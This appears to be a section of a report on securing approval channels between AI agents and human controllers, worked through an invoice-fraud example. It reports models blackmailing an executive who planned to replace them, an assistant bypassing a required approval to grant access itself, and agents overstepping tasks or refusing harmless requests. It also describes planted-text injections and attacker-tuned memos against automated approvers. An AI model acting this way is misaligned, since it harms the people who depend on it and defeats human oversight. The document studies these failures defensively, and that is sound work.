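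Much of this work aims to prove which agent is acting and on whose behalf. That helps the company's auditor, but it doesn't prove to the subagent that the controller is the person replying. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that ties an agent's actions to a responsible person through signed, time-limited permissions. It leaves out the theft of an employee's login details, which it treats as a separate problem. If an attacker stole the controller's login details and used them to sign a permission, the records would trace the theft of £18,400 to her.

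### When the controller is on leave

Suppose the altered invoice arrives while the controller is away for two weeks. The subagent's request for approval gets no answer, and the payment run is this afternoon.

An approver's absence can lead an agent to bypass the approval, even if no one has planted text telling it to. In the Biometric Update column, Vuppala describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company software. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried to grant the access directly. Vuppala's remedy is to have the software refuse any such change from the assistant, however urgent, and to let the assistant offer a backup approver if company policy names one.

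Many requests can wait. Holding one payment of £18,400 for a few days might annoy the supplier, but the company can apologise and pay late. A request that gets no answer should therefore always count as refused. But an alarm may mean a theft is under way, so the company needs a deputy who can respond to alarms.

The company should name the deputy before the leave begins and record the start and end dates in the directory. The gateway should activate the deputy only on the controller's signed instruction or from the staff leave records. The controller's out-of-office email isn't a safe trigger, because an attacker with access to her mailbox could edit it to name an accomplice, and a planted paragraph could imitate it.

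The deputy should approve requests under their own name and with their own passkey. If the controller lent the deputy her phone, the auditor could no longer tell who had decided what. The deputy may also need narrower powers than the controller, because attackers can often learn from an automatic reply that she is away, and the deputy probably knows the suppliers less well. For example, the deputy could hold any payment and approve ordinary invoices, but need a second person's approval to change a supplier's bank account.

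The company also has to decide whether the deputy can appoint somebody else. At the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, the *CEO/President’s Delegation of Authority* lets staff pass on authority they have received unless a rule expressly prevents it. This is convenient in an organisation where people know one another and senior executives answer for the result. For approvals that release money at an agent's request, it seems safer to forbid this by default, because each further delegation gives an attacker another person to impersonate. The company can list a second deputy in the directory in case the first is ill.

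### When the alarm is about the controller

Suppose the invoice subagent finds that the controller has approved three payments to a supplier with no purchase orders. She may have a good explanation, she may be stealing from the company, or somebody may have taken over her account and phone. The directory lists her as responsible for payments, so by default a warning about her would go to her. A dishonest controller could dismiss it, and an attacker using her account could read it and hide the evidence.

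The alarm needs to go to somebody outside her control, such as an internal auditor or a board member. The deputy is usually a poor choice because they may report to her. In a small company with no auditor, the outside accountant could receive it. The gateway can detect some of these conflicts because its records show whose passkey approved the payments.

The subagent can't recognise all of them, so it also needs a way to contact someone other than the controller. But if it can choose any recipient, an attacker can use planted text to influence that choice. The company could limit it to two names in the directory, the controller and the auditor. An attacker who influenced the choice would then gain little, since both are real employees whom the company selected in advance.

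Approval requests should never move in this way. Otherwise, an attacker could use the paragraph in the altered invoice to claim that the controller was under investigation and the auditor was handling bank changes. The request would then go to the auditor, who has never dealt with the supplier. The auditor should be able to hold a payment but not approve a new account.

A false accusation could also harm the controller. When a researcher posing as Ash's owner invented a story about a dangerous man, Ash emailed it to all its contacts. The gateway should send an accusation to only one person, with the documents it came from. It shouldn't suspend the controller's access on the subagent's word, because an attacker might want her suspended just before a payment run.

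The auditor then has to decide whether to ask her about the payments. If somebody has stolen her phone or copied her login, she may be able to confirm within a minute that she never approved them, but if she is guilty, asking will warn her. The auditor could first hold any further payments to that supplier and save a copy of the approval records, so that a warning would help her much less. The auditor should then speak to her in person or ring a number from the staff records, because somebody else may be using her company chat account.

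## What authentication costs and how to keep the channel usable

A signed approval, a phone call to the supplier and a second person's consent make the theft of £18,400 harder, but they take time. If the company required them for every message, the controller would look for ways around them, and some of the subagents' warnings would never reach her. The sensible amount of checking depends on how useful the channel is and which messages the checks apply to.

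### What an open channel is worth

Francesca Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, measured one benefit of giving a model a way to escalate a problem. She reused a scenario from Anthropic in which a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. Gomez tested ten models in 66,600 trials, with and without measures adapted from those companies use against dishonest employees. Without these measures, the models blackmailed the executive in 38.7% of trials on average. With an escalation channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.2%. Adding a compliance bulletin lowered it to 0.85%.

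This is a large effect, but it comes from one invented scenario with no attacker, and it shows only that models behaved better, not that anybody received a useful warning. The channel also promised a response. A channel that nobody answers might help much less, so its value depends partly on the controller having attention to spare. Because the pause is guaranteed, a model or an attacker that only wants delay can get it by raising an alarm.

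### Five separate costs

"Friction" covers several costs that fall on different people, and a measure that lowers one can raise another.

| Cost | When the company pays it | What the evidence gives |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's time | Each time she reads a request | A median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, depending on the screen, in Hossain and colleagues' study |
| Delay in an emergency | When a response has to wait for her phone or a second person | No measurement with real approvers |
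| Harmless actions refused | When a screen gives her or a model a mistaken reason to object | 8% to 14% of legitimate requests in the same study |
| Engineering work | Before the channel opens, and again for each new tool | About 5,600 lines of code for Kodathala and colleagues' gateway |
| True warnings never sent | When sending one needs proof or permission the subagent lacks | No direct measurement |

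The processing delay hardly matters. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and about as long to verify the passkey's signature, excluding network delay and the human's response time.

Demands for proof can stop warnings from arriving, and this loss is the easiest to overlook because it leaves no record. Extra effort doesn't deter a software agent, but a form may require an invoice number that the alarm lacks, or the subagent's instructions may tell it to report only confirmed fraud. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 runs produced 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones. If a demand for proof stopped a third of both, the company would avoid checking about 67 false alarms, saving roughly £600 at 15 minutes each and £36 an hour. It would also lose three true warnings. If each of those would have prevented a theft of £18,400,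 the company would lose £55,200. The demand for proof would still lose money overall if only one in 90 of the lost warnings would have prevented such a theft.

A company can test for this by planting an altered invoice in a trial run and counting how often an alarm reaches a person.

### Approval in ordinary use

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 95 of 100 requests if 95 were harmless. The figure doesn't show how often users read the prompts they approved.

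*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they check both the code an agent writes and the actions it asks to take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than the rest, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and answer more prompts. These are volunteers' self-reports, but they suggest that a controller who checks invoices meticulously may still approve a subagent's requests without close review.

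Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the consequences of the action. An attacker can influence some of these, for instance by adding a deadline. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. If the controller has approved thirty address changes in a row, the software shouldn't start approving them for her on that basis.

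They also recommend letting people refuse either a single action or a whole approach. Suppose the controller refuses the new bank account, and the subagent then asks to create a new supplier record with the same account number. A second button, "no new account for this supplier", would save her from refusing the same request in several forms.

Badly handled approval requests can do lasting damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review of approval requests was a factor in 105 reports, the model in 168 and the surrounding software in 218, and many reports had more than one cause. Of the cases with actual or demonstrated harm and a known outcome, 40% ended in permanent loss. The study also describes how safeguards wear people down. When a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, blocks legitimate work,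 the software keeps offering to run the command outside it, and eventually the user switches the sandbox off. People publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so the counts don't show how often approvals fail in general.

### Rules that people write for themselves

One way to reduce prompts is to let people decide in advance which actions to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

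One group approved every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that overreached, to the people in the group. The third group wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
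|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because a person approved them.

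After adjustment, the rule-writing group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved everything. Its difference from the model-screened group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the time saved compared with approving everything was too uncertain to treat as a real effect. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Because the simulated lounge pass cost nothing, participants may have been more generous than they would be with their own money.

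The first two columns show that cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people visibly better at blocking overreach, although a common piece of advice is to ask less often so that people pay more attention. A session of a few minutes is probably too short for fatigue to matter, so this doesn't contradict the evidence from clinics on repeated reminders, but removing prompts isn't enough to make the remaining ones effective.

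In the invoice case, the rule should set the conditions for a bank change before anyone sends the controller a persuasive message. "No bank change without a recorded call to the supplier" does this, while "Ask me about bank changes" still leaves her to judge each request when it arrives.

### Why catching more attacks means more questions

Software could also save her time by asking only about dangerous actions, but it is hard for software to tell which actions are dangerous. Weng's prototype let through 10.0% of 1,330 known command abuses but marked 87.0% of 28,798 ordinary commands as uninspectable.

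Both figures depend on the prototype's list of trusted tools. When the prototype couldn't inspect an ordinary command, it was nearly always because the tool was missing from the list. Removing tools from the list would stop more abuses but raise the second figure, and adding tools would do the reverse. Weng concludes that this trade-off can be adjusted but not eliminated in software that evaluates a command only from the outside.

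The 87.0% may overstate the burden in daily work. The ordinary commands came from a catalogue of more than 6,500 tools, but most people use a small number repeatedly, so a short list could cover much of one person's daily use. A better inspector also helps somewhat. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise more kinds of risky file access, the share of abuses it let through fell from 15.0% to 10.0%.

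A company can decide tool by tool. Let $c$ be the cost of one prompt, $p$ the chance that a given use of the tool is harmful, $r$ the chance that the reviewer would catch it, and $D$ the damage. Letting the tool run without asking is worthwhile when

$$c > r \times p \times D$$

A prompt that takes 20 seconds costs about £0.20 at £36 an hour. If each harmful use would cost £18,400 and the reviewer catches half of them, the company should let the tool run without a prompt only if fewer than one use in 46,000 is harmful. Looking up a purchase order probably meets that standard, but changing a bank account certainly doesn't.

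### Harmless actions refused

A clearer screen can also lead people and models to refuse things they should allow. With Kodathala and colleagues' trusted card, for example, language models refused 16% of harmless requests, and the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 39%. The same models refused none of those requests when they saw only the agent's description.

In 88 of these 103 refusals, the models objected to dummy text in the test material, which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw hardly affects the card's success against attacks, because even if every refusal that mentioned the dummy text counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of attacks.

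The accident is still instructive because real cards also contain odd-looking text. A controller may wrongly refuse a card that shows an internal code instead of the supplier's name they expected. Mistaken refusals can also interfere with other defences. Suppose the gateway locks out a subagent after three refusals, and the subagent makes ten harmless requests. If each request has an independent 16% chance of refusal, the subagent has about a 21% chance of being locked out. If the chance of refusal is 2%, the chance of a lockout is below one in a thousand.

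People show the same tendency. In Hossain and colleagues' study, they approved 91.7% of legitimate requests when shown a short description, but 85.8% when the screen was arranged around the consequence. Whether the added protection justifies the extra refusals depends on how rare harmful requests are. Half of the requests in the study were harmful. If only one in 100 were, and people behaved in the same way, there would be about 19 mistaken refusals for each harmful approval avoided. That ratio is well worth accepting for changes to bank details, but not for queries about missing purchase-order numbers.

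### Fewer requests with more in them

The fuller screens in that study also took longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description, 38.6 seconds with a full log, and 33.2 seconds when the same facts were arranged around the consequence. For a controller with 40 requests a day, that adds up to about 11, 26 and 22 minutes. Both fuller screens were also considerably more tiring than the short description. The results were too uncertain to show that the arranged screen reduced harmful approvals compared with the log.

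It makes sense to show a history of the subagent's work only for requests whose meaning depends on earlier steps, such as sending out a file that the subagent assembled from several invoices. For a change of bank account, the old and new account numbers matter more than that history.

The software that tracks those earlier steps can also block some actions without asking anyone. In tests with one small model, it cut the runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 of 120 to 100. When its records had gaps, though, blocking every action it couldn't judge reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

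Another approach is to let the agent work freely but delay when its changes take effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. When commands had hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed them in 8 of 11 tasks, and the remaining changes were still held for the user's review.

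The invoice subagent could likewise prepare all forty matches for the controller to review together before the payment run. Changes to bank details would still need separate approval. Holding changes for review doesn't help once information has left the company, because the company can't take it back.

### Letting a model approve

The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools return. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses 17% of real actions in which an agent oversteps its task, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues. Weng cites a separate stress test that also found substantial misses, especially when the scope of the user's request was unclear.

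Wu, Chen and colleagues compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 development tasks in which a naive approach causes harm. The second, which they built, has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each is paired with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

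| | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-tool tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the classifying, so these results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Comparing the second and third rows is still fair, because the agent, the approving model and the surrounding software were the same in both.

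Caper did better because its approver saw what the command did. The system saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command in a container with no network, and records which files changed and which secrets the command read. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, so an approver that sees only the command's text can't tell which it will do. Without the report, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

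This offers a partial way out of Weng's trade-off, since looking at effects reduced both the harm and the mistaken refusals. It took only about three seconds for a typical approval and cost about two cents per task. But it works only for actions that the software can undo, which excludes bank transfers. The nearest equivalent for the invoice case would be to apply the bank change to a copy of the supplier database and show the controller which of today's payments would go to a different account.

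### How an automated approver can be persuaded

A model that approves actions may read text written by an attacker, such as a payment memo, a file name or a comment in a command. Withholding tool results from auto mode's classifier removes one route for planted text, but a compromised agent still writes the tool calls that the classifier reads. Caper's approver does receive tool results, along with an instruction not to obey anything in them. Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might plant text that ends up in the report, delay the harm until after the trial run, or split it into steps that each look innocent. Neither of their benchmarks includes such an attacker.

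The 98% success rate of language models with Kodathala and colleagues' trusted card has the same gap, because the researchers fixed the attacks in advance. Attackers who can revise their text do far better, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's forged approvals showed. An automated approver is much easier to practise on than the controller, because anyone who can use the same model can try a hundred versions of a memo in private and send only the one that worked. If the company uses one model for all its approvals, a successful memo may also work on every request of that kind.

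A model that approves requests can resist persuasion and still lack the facts it needs. If it has no way to phone a supplier, for example, it can judge only whether the claim that the supplier has changed banks sounds plausible.

The company can still save a good deal of effort with such a model if it limits what the model can approve on its own. The model could approve routine queries and reversible actions, and refer anything doubtful to the controller. It could refuse or question an irreversible action, but its approval would only pass the request on to her. An attacker who persuaded the model would then still need her approval to get any money. Her screen should not show that a model has approved the request, because she might then check it less carefully.

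### A tiered rule for the invoice case

When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Reversibility also gives the company a sensible way to decide how much authentication to demand:

| Step | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Send an alarm | Nothing from the subagent except the message, to which the gateway adds the sender and the sources | Reporting that an invoice looks altered |
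| Take a reversible step | The controller's ordinary sign-in, and an automatic end after four hours | Holding one payment, pausing one subagent |
| Take an irreversible step | A trusted card and her passkey, plus a recorded call to the supplier for bank details | Paying a new account, sending the supplier list outside the company |

Under this rule, a subagent with weak evidence can still get the controller's attention. She can respond within seconds, even if her phone is in another room, and a mistaken response wastes a few hours. The slow checks apply to the steps an attacker needs in order to profit.

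The gateway should use a fixed list of tools to classify steps as reversible or irreversible, since a compromised subagent would describe every action as reversible. Changing a bank account number belongs with the irreversible steps because, although the company can change it back, it may not be able to recover a payment made in the meantime. Sending supplier data to a "security team" for checking is also irreversible. A hold is reversible only until the delay causes damage.

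When a four-hour hold ends, the payment should return to its earlier state. If it went out automatically, an attacker would only have to wait. A payment to a familiar account that already had a valid approval can go ahead, while one to an unapproved account remains unsent.

### A false alarm meant to cause delay

Now suppose the attacker wants to disrupt the payment run rather than take the £18,400. The attacker might be a rival of the supplier who wants the company to pay late, or an extortionist who wants to show that the run can be stopped. Half an hour before the run, planted text leads the invoice subagent to report that someone has taken over the orchestrator and is changing supplier accounts. The alarm takes little effort to send, and stopping the run in response would cause the harm the attacker wants.

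The controller can limit the damage by holding only the payments that fit the alarm. In a run of 60 payments, the gateway compares each one with the bank's record of past payments and with the signed approvals, neither of which the agents can edit. If 57 go to accounts the company has paid before, for amounts she has approved, they can go out on time. She holds the other three, so an attacker who wanted to stop the whole run has delayed only three payments that might have needed a second look anyway.

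An attacker can aim at one supplier instead. Suppose the £18,400 invoice carries a 2% discount, worth £368, if it is paid today. A hold is worth placing if it costs less than the earlier limit of about £660, so the controller should hold the payment and lose the discount. If the attacker causes a hold like this every month, each decision looks correct on its own, but the company loses £4,416 a year without any theft.

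Limiting the number of holds would stop this, but the attacker could then use up the limit with false alarms before sending the fraudulent invoice. A better answer is to let the controller end the delay without trusting either the alarm or the invoice, by paying the amount on the purchase order into the account the company has used for years. If somebody altered the invoice, the thief gets nothing. If the alarm was false and the supplier hasn't changed banks, the supplier gets its money on time and the company keeps the discount.

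This doesn't work for a new supplier, which has no earlier account, or for one that really has changed banks. Those payments must wait for the phone call, but the company's rule already requires that call for every new account, so the false alarm adds little delay. If the controller pays the old account and the supplier has closed it, the bank will usually return the money, and the supplier gets paid a few days late.
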